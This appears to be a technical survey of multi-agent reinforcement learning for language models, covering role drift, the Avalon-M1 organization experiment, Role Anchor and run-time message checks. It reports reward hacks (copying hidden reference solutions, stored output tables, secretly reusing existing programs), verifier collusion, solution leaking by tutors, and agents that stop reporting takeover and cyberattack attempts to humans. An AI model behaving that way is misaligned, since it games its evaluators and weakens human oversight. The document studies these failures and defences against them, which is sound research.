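Pseudo-parallelism means starting sub-agents on pointless jobs to collect a bonus for parallel work. Kimi K2.5's reward for finished subtasks does not fully prevent this, because a sub-agent can finish a pointless job.

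Verifier collusion can occur when the verifier is a language model from the same family as the model it checks. The two may come to share errors until the verifier's approval no longer indicates whether an answer is correct. For example, when counting the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE", both might learn to overlook the second E, so that the verifier approves the wrong answer, 2,520, and the solver earns a reward for it. This can happen without any intent to collude. One defence is to train the verifier against something other than a language model's opinion. Zhang cites CriticLean, which uses the Lean proof checker.

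| Failure | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Free-riding | Measured. Zhang and colleagues recorded the reasoner's influence falling almost to zero. |
| False parallelism | Argued. Zhang describes the incentive and Kimi's countermeasures, but gives no rate of pointless sub-agents. |
| Verifier collusion | Argued. Zhang describes the risk and suggests separate tests of the verifier, but gives no measured case of joint drift. |

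The survey states that researchers have directly measured at least two of its five failures, without identifying which.

Zhang also describes a related collapse, in which an orchestrator sends nearly all the work to one sub-agent that is slightly better than the others. The others may be capable too, so a developer should check how often each sub-agent receives work before concluding that it is lazy.

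It is hard to tell from ordinary rollouts whether a sub-agent was worth starting. If the team succeeds, the trace doesn't show whether the orchestrator would also have succeeded alone. During evaluation, a developer can check this by running the orchestrator alone on the same task.

### Removing or replacing an agent

The following test works for any agent whose messages a developer can intercept:

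1. Score the trained team on held-out questions and save the result for each one.
2. Replace the agent's messages with blank ones and run all the later steps again. If the agent also writes the final answer, have ordinary code copy the answer from its partner's last message.
3. Put the agent back with its original, untrained weights and the same role prompt, and run the team again. If the agents share weights, load a second copy of the model for this role.
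4. Repeat step 2 with the whole team untrained, to find out whether the agent mattered before training.

| Score with blank messages | Score with an untrained copy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The agent is idle, or another agent duplicates its work |
| Lower | Same | The team needs the role, but training this agent added nothing |
| Lower | Lower | The agent contributes, and its training matters |
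| Same | Lower | The agent has learned to stay out of the way, and an untrained copy disrupts its partner |
| Higher | Same or higher | The agent is harming the team |

As with counterfactual credit, two agents that duplicate each other can each appear unnecessary when blanked alone, so the developer should also blank both together. A lower score with an untrained copy may only reflect a format mismatch between the copy and its partner, as could have happened when *Stronger-MAS* swapped two agents' weights. The developer can usually spot such a mismatch by reading a few traces.

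The developer should compare results question by question. Suppose blanking the agent turns 12 correct answers out of 500 into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into correct ones. The score drops by 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.9, so the test shows no clear effect. With fewer questions, it would be hard to rule out a drop of two points or more.

If blanking the agent lowered the untrained team's score but not the trained team's, the agent became idle during training. If it made no difference for either team, the task may never have needed two agents. This is quite possible in ReMA, where both agents run the same model and receive the same question, so the planner can do anything the reasoner can. If a single-model baseline with the same amount of text scores just as high, deleting the idle agent saves money without losing accuracy.

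Before deleting a verifier, though, the developer should run the earlier test with inserted errors, because even a good verifier can't improve results on questions the solver already gets right.

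## Letting training choose the roles

In most of the programs described so far, a designer wrote down the jobs before training. A designer can instead leave the jobs open and let the reward determine how the agents divide the work. This makes sense when nobody knows the best division in advance and no stage has to do a particular job for reasons such as privacy or auditing.

Roles can emerge this way even in small games. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) trained seven agents, each with its own adapter and no role label, on Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Three agents became eaters and collected about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned the river and collected none, and one barely moved. The same training method produced no coordination in a version of the cooking game Overcooked where each agent can reach every ingredient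 and tool, yet the team still earned a high reward. Roles therefore seem to emerge only where dividing the work helps.

Similarly, two agents in *LangMARL* (2026) began as interchangeable problem solvers on programming tasks. Over five epochs, one came to specialize in writing code and the other in reviewing it.

### How Avalon-M1 trains an organization

The largest experiment of this kind is *Avalon-M1*, by the company General Reasoning. Its model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. A chief agent, called the CEO, receives the task and decides how many specialists to hire, up to eight. It gives each one a title, a written job description and a set of tools, and can fire or replace specialists later. The agents share files and a message board, and any agent can read everything a teammate has done.

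The CEO and the specialists all run on the same weights, so they differ only in their prompts and in what they have read and done. Training adds up the rewards that all the agents in a rollout earned:

R = Σₖ Σₜ rₖₜ

Here k indexes the agents and t indexes the tokens each one produced. The algorithm compares R across 16 rollouts of the same task and gives the same advantage to every token generated in a rollout, regardless of which agent produced it.

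*LangMARL* found that a shared reward without credit for individual agents did clearly worse in two games. General Reasoning may have avoided this problem by averaging over far more data. Each update used at least 3,200 rollouts (200 groups of 16), and up to 14,400 late in training. Its results show that a shared reward can work, but it didn't report a run with individual credit, so we can't tell whether that would have worked better.

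A time limit gives the agents a reason to work in parallel. Suppose a software project has 120 tests. One agent working alone gets 40 to pass every hour, while a team of three plans for half an hour and then gets 90 to pass every hour. Without a limit, both pass all 120 and earn the same reward. With a two-hour limit, the single agent passes 80 and the team passes 120. With a half-hour limit, the single agent passes 20 and the team none. General Reasoning raised the limit from two hours to just over five during training and chose many tasks that give partial credit for unfinished work.

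The reward also includes a penalty for each specialist the CEO could have hired but didn't. Like Kimi K2.5's bonus for starting sub-agents, the penalty stops the model from doing everything alone. It also makes the number of hires weak evidence that the task needed them. The titles and job descriptions are more informative, because the penalty doesn't depend on them.

### What the organization adds to one agent

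Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This average includes runs with one agent as well as runs with hires, so part of the gain may come from better individual work. At the end of training, one agent alone averaged 48.7%, while organizations with up to two, four and eight hires averaged 52.8%, 53.2% and 52.3%. Allowing two hires brought most of the benefit, and raising the limit from four to eight brought none on average.

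General Reasoning compared the eight-hire organization with two other ways of using more computation. In one, a single agent couldn't submit its answer until it had produced as many tokens as the organization. In the other, eight agents worked independently and the same model then chose one of their answers. The table gives scores in per cent, and the average covers the 14 benchmarks with results for all four set-ups.

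| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, equal tokens | Eight independent agents | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 37.0 |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (hard-to-find facts) | 19.3 | 20.7 | 35.8 | 28.0 |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | 23.8 | 38.8 | 34.8 | 39.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 27.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 23.5 |
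| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 48.3 | 42.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 |
| Average of 14 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.5 | 56.3 |

The extra tokens alone recovered about four-fifths of the organization's gain on the 11 benchmarks where it beat a single agent, and about nine-tenths across all 14. The organization had a clearer advantage where the work could be divided, as on JobBench.

It didn't help on the coding benchmarks. It scored lower than a single agent on two of the three, although the difference on SWE-Bench Pro was only two tasks out of 51. On the third, ProgramBench, it scored 0.6 points higher.

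The main benefit was speed. General Reasoning estimated how long each run would take at fixed processing speeds, and the organization took about a third as long as a single agent using the same number of tokens. The estimated average for a proof was 48 minutes instead of 132. This fits the training objective, which limited time and so made parallel work valuable.

General Reasoning didn't have enough computing power to run an important control, a single agent trained on the same tasks with a matched amount of compute. About 90% of the training tokens came from rollouts with several agents, so the single agent in the table had much less training in working alone. Zeng and colleagues found that a model trained alone often did as well as a jointly trained team, and the same could be true here.

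Some evidence suggests that the training taught Avalon-M1-Mini how to use the organization. With eight hires, it scored higher than as a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, while two other models, Nemotron 3 Super and Inkling Small, each scored lower on 12. But those two had never trained with these tools, so unfamiliarity may explain their results.

### How the division of labour changed

The CEO's hiring and planning changed considerably during training. The first and last two rows of this table cover software projects that the agents had to build from scratch.

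| Measure | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hires with a lead role, such as Lead Engineer | 1% | 11% |
| Hires with a reviewing role, such as verifier | 13% | 26% |
| Rollouts with at least one peer review | 40% | 67% |
| Opening plans that split the code by component | 71% | 36% |
| Opening plans with one main builder, plus testers and reviewers | 22% | 49% |

Early teams typically gave each specialist a component of the program. Later teams more often had one agent write the core while others tested it, reviewed it and filled gaps. In a project to build a chess engine, for example, the Lead Engineer reported that 1,150 of 1,270 tests were passing and listed which teammate was handling each group of failures.

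These leads did little managing. They made twice as many tool calls that produced work as other specialists did, and spent only 6.5% of their calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. They were central because the other specialists followed their work, reading the lead's record 15 times as often as another teammate's.

Reviewers often helped. In a mathematics task, one found a counterexample to a lemma in a teammate's proof, and the team submitted a different proof that earned full marks. In a betting task, an analyst showed that a colleague's model lost money on new data, and the CEO stopped the trading. Reviews could also be wrong. One agent tried to correct a teammate's accurate description of a four-carbon ring in a molecule, and the teammate had to explain the mistake.

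Longer rollouts could explain much of the rise in peer review. The average rollout grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours as General Reasoning relaxed the time limit. If reviews arrived at a constant rate, this alone would raise the share of rollouts with at least one review from 40% to about 63%. But two other measures suggest a real change in behaviour. The number of tokens organizations used on reviews rose from about 900 to 2,900 per hour, and the share of reviewers among hires doubled.

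The change in planning is better established. On three held-out software benchmarks, the share of plans that split the code by component fell from 62% to 17%. The time limit was always 12 hours, so a longer limit can't explain the drop.

It is less clear that the new division improved the results. Lead roles became common in software building, but organizations didn't help on the coding benchmarks. General Reasoning didn't test the effect of each change separately. One could test this directly by giving the final model the same project twice, once with a plan split by component and once with a single main builder.

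Training also did not invent these roles from nothing. The designers imposed a CEO who hires, and before reinforcement learning they fine-tuned the model on 38,374 examples from another model, GLM-5.2. The model's original training data presumably also contained many descriptions of engineering teams. General Reasoning acknowledges that all of this may have shaped the result, so the experiment shows which familiar arrangements the reward favoured.

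### Reward hacks

Agents can cheat when a reward leaves the method open. Some recovered reference solutions from files or project histories, and others answered from stored tables of outputs. When the task was to write a program from scratch, some submissions secretly relied on an existing one. In other tasks, giving the same answer every time earned much of the score.

When General Reasoning blocked one way of cheating, agents often found another, so it had to keep auditing rollouts throughout training. It made 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks, though many repaired ordinary faults such as crashes and broken tests. The paper doesn't compare how often organizations and single agents cheated.

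A shared advantage probably makes the effects of a hack harder to contain. If one specialist copies a hidden solution, training also reinforces its teammates' work, including a reviewer's approval of the copied code. The team's division of labour can then look successful even though the reward came from the copying.

### Refusing harmful actions and reporting them

General Reasoning also tested whether agents would refuse harmful actions and report them to people. It ran three scenarios 30 times at each of ten checkpoints, starting at step 50. In the first, the agents could take control from a human committee. In the second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack to get credit for a task they couldn't solve. In the third, engineers had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report.

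| Scenario | Refusal | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control | No agent took control in 300 runs | 100% of runs | At most 7% from step 100 |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined the attack | 77% of runs | 20% at step 100, then 0–3% from step 150 |
| Safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190, 53% at step 200 |

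Refusal stayed nearly universal in all three scenarios, while reporting fell and stayed low in two of them. In the third, reporting fell and then recovered, and the difference between steps 50 and 200 wasn't statistically significant.

The agents usually still considered reporting in their reasoning. In the cyberattack scenario, they considered alerting the evaluation team in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, but in only 70% at step 200. From step 186, General Reasoning changed the model that played the agents pressing for the attack, but reporting had already almost disappeared by then.

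General Reasoning suggests that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organization. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't isolate the cause. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a single agent might have had the same effect, and so might the time limit, since any action that doesn't raise the score uses up time. Training one version with a single agent and another with rewards for justified reports would help separate these explanations. The experiments also didn't measure how often the model reported at step 0, before reinforcement learning began.

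Training on a shared reward didn't make the agents more cooperative in general either. In one game, each of eight agents could take a small guaranteed payoff or try for a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share who tried to cooperate fell from 98% to 56%. Their reasoning increasingly mentioned the risk that others wouldn't join in.

### Deriving roles from earlier runs

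A more cautious approach is to observe how a team behaves, extract roles from the recordings, and assign those roles in later runs. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ExRole*, did this with three agents that take turns searching for evidence and answering questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the team on training questions. For the MuSiQue dataset, they used 64 runs, which gave 323 records of individual turns.
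2. Describe each turn with 30 numbers, such as how often the agent has searched and whether it has found evidence so far.
3. Train a small network to compress those numbers into a form that predicts the agent's next action, whether it will find evidence later, and the run's final reward. Then group similar turns into clusters.
4. Match each cluster to one of four prepared role types (researcher, coordinator, verifier and analyst), and give the resulting instructions to the agents in new runs.

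The prediction step groups turns by what they tend to lead to as well as by how they look. For example, if two agents have searched equally often but only one usually finds evidence soon afterwards, the network can separate them. The data determine which of the four role types the team uses and when each is typical, but a person wrote those types in advance, so the procedure can't discover any others.

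Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO and extra credit for individual turns. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent on 200 questions from each dataset.

| Team | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 16.5 | 36.5 | 27.0 |
| Three agents, no roles | 20.0 | 38.0 | 33.5 |
| Three agents, hand-written roles | 13.0 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| Three agents, random roles | 16.5 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
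| Three agents, derived roles | 31.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 |

The first two columns appear to show a large benefit from derived roles, while hand-written roles did worse than no roles. On HotpotQA, where the agents had to search all of Wikipedia, the team with derived roles did worse than every other three-agent team.

A more careful comparison on MuSiQue makes even the first result doubtful. Liu and colleagues trained four versions with the same random seed, each with or without derived roles and with or without the extra credit. The complete method scored 30.0%, and the version with neither scored 29.0%, a difference of two questions. Yet the version with neither scored nine points more than the team without roles in the table. Since both lacked derived roles, they must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their training, so most of the apparent gain probably didn't come from the roles.

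The evidence that the agents followed the derived roles is better. Liu and colleagues changed the speaking order and moved each role between agents, without further training. The researcher searched on 96.6% of its turns, the analyst on 85.8% and the verifier on 61.3%. Behaviour varied about 50 to 60 times as much between roles as between agents in the same role. This is partly expected, because the agents shared weights and received their roles as written instructions. But the instructions did have a consistent effect, which many role prompts lack.

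### Keeping a role that no designer assigned

The earlier definition of role drift depends on each agent having an assigned job, so it doesn't apply to agents without one. When roles emerge from optimizing the reward, a change in which agent does what may be the intended result of training. A developer can still ask several narrower questions about roles.

One question is whether an agent does the job its teammates expect. In an Avalon organization, the CEO writes a job description for each specialist, and a developer can test the specialist against that description, as with any other role prompt. General Reasoning counted job titles and measured some of the leads' behaviour, but didn't run such tests.

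The descriptions can also change during training, because the same reward trains the CEO. A specialist might follow its description perfectly at every checkpoint while the CEO's descriptions gradually stop including source checking. A developer could test whether the descriptions or the specialists' adherence to them changed by giving job descriptions from an early checkpoint to specialists from a late one. If those specialists still do the jobs, the change is in the descriptions.

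Liu and colleagues tested whether a role stays the same when another agent takes it over. If it does, a developer can name the role, reuse it and move it between agents. A role that works only for one agent at one point in the conversation may be a pattern that the team happened to develop. A role that passes the test isn't necessarily useful, though, and the developer would still need to remove or replace the agent to find out whether the team depends on the role.

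Nothing forces an agent to keep to a job, even one the group assigned. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) compares role prompts with the formal roles in models of organizations. A role prompt states what an agent should do and what it may or must do, but nothing in it makes those rules binding. In one of General Reasoning's scenarios, eight crew members had too little air, but six could survive if two left. When the crew drew lots, the agents chosen complied 61% of the time at step 50 and 68% at step 200. In two of the 30 runs at step 200, most of those chosen refused, nobody else volunteered, and the air ran out for everyone still aboard.

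Finally, a developer can set requirements for the team as a whole, for example, that no private detail leaves the system or that some member tells a human about an attempted attack. These requirements don't depend on which roles emerge, so the developer can test them at every checkpoint. Testing whether the organizations reported attempts to take control would have exposed a problem by step 100, when their benchmark scores were still improving.

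## Holding stages to their roles during training

Stages drift from their roles when doing so doesn't lower the reward, so one remedy is to add a penalty for drift to the training objective. Cao and colleagues propose a penalty called Role Anchor, which applies when training changes how a stage's role prompt affects its output. It needs only the role prompt, a neutral prompt and a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, whereas local rewards require a definition of a good output for each stage.

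### How Role Anchor works

The penalty starts from the role utility u(h, v), which is the log-probability of token v after the text h under the role prompt minus the same quantity under the neutral prompt. At each position in the stage's output, Role Anchor takes the five tokens that the current model considers most likely and subtracts their average utility from each one. This step is called centering:

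ū(h, v) = u(h, v) − average of u over the five tokens

The frozen copy of the starting model gives a second set of centered utilities for the same five tokens. The penalty L is the squared difference between the two sets, averaged over tokens and positions, and training maximizes

E[R] − λ · (sum of L over all stages with a role)

where R is the final reward and λ sets the penalty's strength.

Suppose a decomposer has written "What was the earlier band of" and can continue with only three tokens: "#1", "Andrew" or "the". It keeps to its role if it writes "#1", but not if it inserts a name by writing "Andrew". The table gives the numbers for the tokens in that order.

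| Model | Neutral prompt | Role prompt | Role utility | Centered utility | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.69, −0.69, 0 | 0.69, −0.69, 0 | 0 |
| Plants less under both prompts | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.73, 0.09, 0.18 | 0.37, −1.01, −0.32 | 0.69, −0.69, 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the role prompt | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.32 |
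| Plants more under both prompts | 0.125, 0.75, 0.125 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 | 0.98, −0.41, 0.29 | 0.69, −0.69, 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the model has improved under both prompts. All three utilities have fallen by 0.32, and centering removes this uniform shift. Without centering, the penalty would be about 0.10 and would discourage the improvement. In the third row, the role prompt no longer has any effect. The centered utilities of "#1" and "Andrew" have each moved by 0.69, so the penalty is (0.69² + 0.69² + 0) / 3, or 0.32.

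The last row shows that Role Anchor can preserve the effect of the role prompt without preserving the behaviour the prompt specifies. "Andrew" is as likely under the role prompt as in the third row, but the penalty is zero because planting has also become more common under the neutral prompt. Cao and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero exactly when every utility has moved by the same amount. They regard such shifts as legitimate learning, but the proof covers harmful shifts as well as useful ones.

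### What the anchored stages did

Cao and colleagues retrained both programs with the penalty, using λ = 0.05 for the reader program and λ = 1.00 for the decomposer program. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Program | Measure | Without anchor | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Reader | Follows altered passages | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Reader | Correct despite an unrelated passage | 0.187 | 0.030 |
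| Decomposer | Accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Decomposer | Sub-questions with a planted name | 0.596 | 0.143 |
| Decomposer | Accuracy without passages | 0.050 | 0.080 |

The reader followed altered passages about as often as before reinforcement learning (0.86), but lost 0.067 in accuracy. With an unrelated passage, it gave the correct answer only 3% of the time. Random guesses on yes/no questions would be right about half the time, so the reader probably declined to answer in most cases, as its role requires.

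The decomposer also kept to its starting behaviour, but accuracy suffered much more. The gain over the untrained program shrank from 0.310 to 0.057. Cao and colleagues report that 86% of the gain was lost, plus or minus 19 points across seeds. The two average gains imply 82%, so the 86% is presumably the average of the shares lost in the three runs. With such a wide spread, one run may have lost about two-thirds of its gain and another all of it.

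Role Anchor holds a stage to what it did before training, including its faults. The starting model broke the rule by including a planted name in about one sub-question in seven, and it still did so about as often after training.

The penalty made training about a fifth slower, mainly because the frozen model has to process each output under both prompts. It needs little extra memory with LoRA, since the frozen model is a second adapter on the same base.

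### Choosing the strength

In a separate comparison of settings, a weak penalty (λ = 0.02) raised the reader's score on altered passages from 0.75 to 0.90. Stronger penalties did not improve the score further, and they lowered accuracy.

Cao and colleagues also report that λ = 0.02 gave the best accuracy of any setting, 0.41 compared with 0.34 without the anchor. They suggest that mild enforcement can help when the reader's memory is less reliable than its passages. However, their main results give 0.447 for the reader without the anchor. Against that figure, λ = 0.02 lowered accuracy by 0.037 instead of raising it by 0.07. Cao and colleagues don't explain why the two figures without the anchor differ, and the gap is larger than the entire loss of accuracy from the anchor in the main results. The claim that the penalty can improve accuracy is therefore unproven.

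For the decomposer, planting fell almost steadily as λ rose from 0 to 1.00. Accuracy dropped as λ rose from 0.10 to 0.50, then partly recovered to 0.35 at λ = 1.00. Cao and colleagues think accuracy recovered because a strong enough anchor forces the decomposer to find a legitimate way to split questions. Noise could also explain the recovery, because the main results give an accuracy of only 0.297 for the same setting. If 0.35 were the right figure, the anchored decomposer would have lost 65% of its 0.310 gain, not 82%.

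### Whether the lost accuracy measures drift

Cao and colleagues take the lost accuracy as a measure of how much of the original gain depended on breaking the role. This is plausible for the decomposer, because its solver was so weak that better sub-questions could hardly have helped, which left planting names as the main way to improve.

But the penalty can also block legitimate learning. Suppose the decomposer learned to write shorter, clearer sub-questions, but only under the role prompt it trained with. Its role utilities would change, so the penalty would apply even though it was doing its job better. Some of the missing 0.253 could be improvement of this kind.

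To show that the anchor redirects learning rather than just suppressing it, Cao and colleagues examined the adapter updates. They defined a "drift direction" as the average update of the unanchored run during the epochs when its behaviour changed most, then measured how closely other updates followed it.

| Measure | Decomposer, no anchor | Decomposer, anchor | Reader, no anchor | Reader, anchor |
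|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the drift direction | +0.50 | −0.06 | +0.22 | +0.006 |
| Similarity of successive updates | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The updates made with the penalty did not point along the drift direction, as they would have if the penalty had only made them smaller. The penalty therefore changed what the stages learned. But the drift direction contains everything the unanchored stage learned in those epochs, including any useful skills, so avoiding it may mean losing those skills as well as preventing drift. The unanchored updates also align with this direction partly because it is their average.

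The decomposer's successive updates pointed in almost unrelated directions under the anchor. This could mean either that it had nothing left to learn without planting or that the penalty blocked whatever was left. The reader's updates had more of a shared direction, which is better evidence that it kept learning.

A more direct test, requiring no further training, would be to replace each planted name in the unanchored decomposer's sub-questions with the matching reference, such as #1, and run the solver again. If accuracy fell from 0.55 to about 0.30, the gain depended on the names. If it were still 0.45, the anchor had suppressed useful learning too. Comparing the anchor with an ordinary KL penalty would also be informative, since that penalty resists all changes in the model's output, not just changes in the role prompt's effect. Cao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

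### Where Role Anchor doesn't apply

Role Anchor requires trainable weights and access to token probabilities under both prompts, so it can't be used on stages that run on closed commercial models. It also requires a fixed role prompt, because if a prompt optimizer rewrites that prompt, the starting model's response to the old wording is no longer a sensible target.

The role prompt must also work before training, because the anchor can only preserve an effect that exists. Cao and colleagues found that their role prompts had only a modest effect before training. They measured this on the original models, but the reader's anchor was a version that had since had supervised fine-tuning. Testing the exact model that serves as the anchor would be safer.

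### What other safeguards guarantee

Most alternatives restrict one route to drift and leave others open.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | What can still happen | Tested against role drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role Anchor | Changing the role prompt's effect costs reward | Behaviour shifts equally under both prompts | Yes, in two programs during training |
| Withholding information | A stage can't copy what it never received | It recalls or infers the information | No |
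| Freezing a stage | Its weights stay the same | Its inputs change, or its partners drift | No |
| Format checks | Outputs have the required form | A well-formed output contains the answer | No, only against changes in language |
| Role-specific rewards | Violations that the judge detects cost reward | The judge misses some | Yes, with tutors during training |
| Varied partners | Habits that suit only one partner earn less | A shortcut works with every partner | No |
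| Run-time checks | Messages go through a check before teammates read them | The violation isn't visible in the message | Yes, but not for drift caused by training |

*HyMem* (2026) withholds information by keeping planning, tool use and work on subtasks in separate contexts and letting only messages with a fixed structure reach the planner. Park and colleagues use a simpler restriction in DAC, where the answerer receives the retrieved documents but not the searcher's reasoning. A searcher that remembers "Malfunkshun" therefore can't pass the name on in its notes, but it can still search for it.

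Freezing can also alternate between stages. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) first trains a planner on the quality of its plans, without scoring the final answer, and then trains an answerer while the planner stays fixed. The planner therefore can't learn to make up for a weak answerer by doing its work, as the decomposer did for the weak solver. The answerer could still learn to ignore the evidence it receives.

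The limits of format checks were apparent in earlier research on language drift, in which agents trained for a shared reward stop using words in their ordinary sense. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) rewarded agents in a translation game for messages that a language model considered natural. This reduced the drift somewhat but didn't preserve the messages' meaning. Tying the messages to images worked better. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) alternated task training with imitation, starting from a model trained on human language, and did better than standard methods at both the task and the language. Neither method would necessarily stop planting, because "What was the name of Malfunkshun, Andrew Wood's earlier band?" is good English.

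A stage may also learn habits that suit only one teammate, and training it with varied partners addresses this weakness. *PopGen* (2026) trained agents with partners that behaved in many different ways. In all four environments, these agents cooperated better with unfamiliar partners than agents from competing methods did. For the decomposer, which partners it trained with would matter more than how many. Planting a name helps any solver that can copy, so training with ten weak solvers would reward planting as reliably as training with one. A few strong solvers would make honest sub-questions more worthwhile.

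### Penalizing the shortcut directly

The strongest evidence for role-specific rewards comes from tutoring, where a tutor must help a student solve a problem without giving away the solution. A tutor that gives away the solution is like a decomposer that puts answers in its subproblems, because both do their partner's work.

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B to tutor a frozen Llama 3.1 8B model, which played the student. The reward was the student's success rate after the conversation, minus a penalty if a judging model found that the tutor had revealed the solution or taught badly. The table gives results on 500 held-out problems.

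| Tutor | Gave away the solution (%) | Student's improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.3 | 11.3 |
| Penalty 0 | 89.5 | 36.2 |
| Penalty 0.5 | 25.1 | 30.9 |
| Penalty 1.0 | 18.4 | 24.7 |
| Penalty 1.5 | 5.4 | 21.2 |

Without a penalty, training made the tutor three times as likely to give away the solution. Freezing the student didn't prevent this, because the tutor was the stage that drifted. A penalty of 0.5 brought the rate slightly below its starting level and kept most of the student's improvement. Anchoring the decomposer sacrificed much more of the improvement in its pipeline, probably because the 0.5B solver often failed even on simple sub-questions, while the student could solve many problems with a hint.

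An alternative to a penalty is to remove the benefit of giving answers away. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried this by testing the student on a new version of the problem and hiding everything the tutor had said, so the student could use only what it had written itself. A tutor with 4 billion parameters still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Adding a rule that withheld the normal reward from any conversation with a revealed solution or a false statement cut this to 31%, while the student's improvement stayed nearly the same.

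This fits the earlier calculation, in which training favours neither the shortcut nor the assigned job when both work equally well. The comparison used one seed and one model size, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The result also depends on the judge. The 2025 study recorded that the untrained base model gave away solutions in 29.3% of conversations. Macina and colleagues, whose definition also counted hints that left the student almost nothing to do, found a rate of 93% for that model and 83% for the 2025 tutor trained from it. A penalty discourages only what its judge counts as a violation, so a developer should read conversations that passed before trusting a low rate.

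Other parts of the role can disappear if the reward doesn't include them. The 2026 tutors stopped asking students to work independently, because the benefits of independent work appear over several problems and each training conversation covered only one.

Altered passages can replace the judge when training a reader. If some training questions come with passages that contradict the model's memory, and the reward goes to answers that match the passage, answering from memory earns less reward. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 such examples, made by replacing the name that answers a question with another of the same type. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) argues that fine-tuning a model on answers it already knows strengthens its reliance on memory, and uses altered passages to counter this. A developer who trains on altered passages needs different alterations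 for testing.

### Checking messages at run time

A developer who can't change a model's weights can still check its messages. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, give each agent a contract that lists what it must do and what it may not do. Before a message reaches the rest of the team, Agent Trajectory Control (ATC) scores it in four ways:

- D_out measures how far the message is from examples of the agent's own role, using numerical representations of the text.
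- D_leak measures how closely it resembles the work of other roles.
- D_ling measures types of statement the role may not make, such as a verifier giving orders.
- D_logic counts the contract rules that the message breaks.

The total is

E = D_out + D_leak + 0.5 · D_ling + 0.75 · D_logic

In a pilot study, messages that broke their role averaged 0.57, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.31 on the four scores, with a total of 1.47, compared with 0.36 for messages that kept to their role. ATC computes a target within the agent's role, has a model rewrite the message to match it, and scores the new version. For example, if a verifier began assigning tasks to its teammates, the model would rewrite its message to announce which parts of the plan the verifier was going to check.

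Maliha and colleagues tested ATC on teams of 5 to 16 agents. On a benchmark of office workflows, a team of 12 agents completed 76.4% of tasks with ATC, 66.8% with a fixed order of communication and 59.2% with role prompts alone. An automated judge rated 93.5% of messages as consistent with the agents' roles with ATC and 78.2% with the fixed order. When the experimenters asked agents to do a teammate's job, the success rate was 70.8% with ATC and 57.9% with the fixed order.

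The lower drift scores are weaker evidence, because ATC rewrites messages to reduce those same scores. The reported number of model calls is also hard to interpret. Rewriting every message should roughly double it, but ATC made 15.2 calls per task, compared with 12.4 for role prompts alone. Rewriting only the messages that scored above 0.50, about a quarter of them, still raised task success to 71.3%.

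Too strict a check does harm of its own, since roles can legitimately overlap. In an audit of 100 messages with such overlap, the normal setting damaged 5.6% and a stricter one 18.4%. (A simple count out of 100 can't give these decimals, so they may be averages over several judgements.)

These experiments concern agents that lose their roles during long conversations, not stages that lose them during training. ATC could catch a planted name if the contract had a rule against it. A reader that answers from memory would be harder to detect, because its "yes" looks the same as one based on the passage.

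### From role contract to release test

1. Write a contract for each stage. Besides the stage's job and its limits, state which source prevails when two disagree. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) deliberately trains models to trust their memory over misleading passages, so what counts as drift for Cao and colleagues' reader is part of the job there.
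2. Turn the contract into a role test, and reserve some questions and alterations for the release test.
3. Finish tuning the prompts and read the results. An optimizer may have rewritten a role, and Role Anchor needs a fixed prompt.
4. Compare the role prompt with a neutral one on the model from which training will start. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, removing the role instructions raised the share of first rounds in which every agent gave its own final answer from at most 12% to at least 84.6%. Part of that increase may be due to the new prompts, which also asked each agent for its best answer. If the role prompt has little effect, rewrite it.
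5. Make the shortcut less useful. Hide information that a stage doesn't need, replace a partner that can't do its job, and include altered passages in the training data.
6. Train once without a role penalty and run the role test at every checkpoint. If the stages keep their roles, no penalty is necessary.
7. If a stage drifts, choose a remedy that can detect the violation. Use a role-specific reward if a judge can recognize it in a single output. Use Role Anchor if no such judge exists but the weights are available, and a run-time check if they aren't.
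8. Try several penalty strengths with at least three seeds each. Choose the weakest one that meets a standard set in advance.
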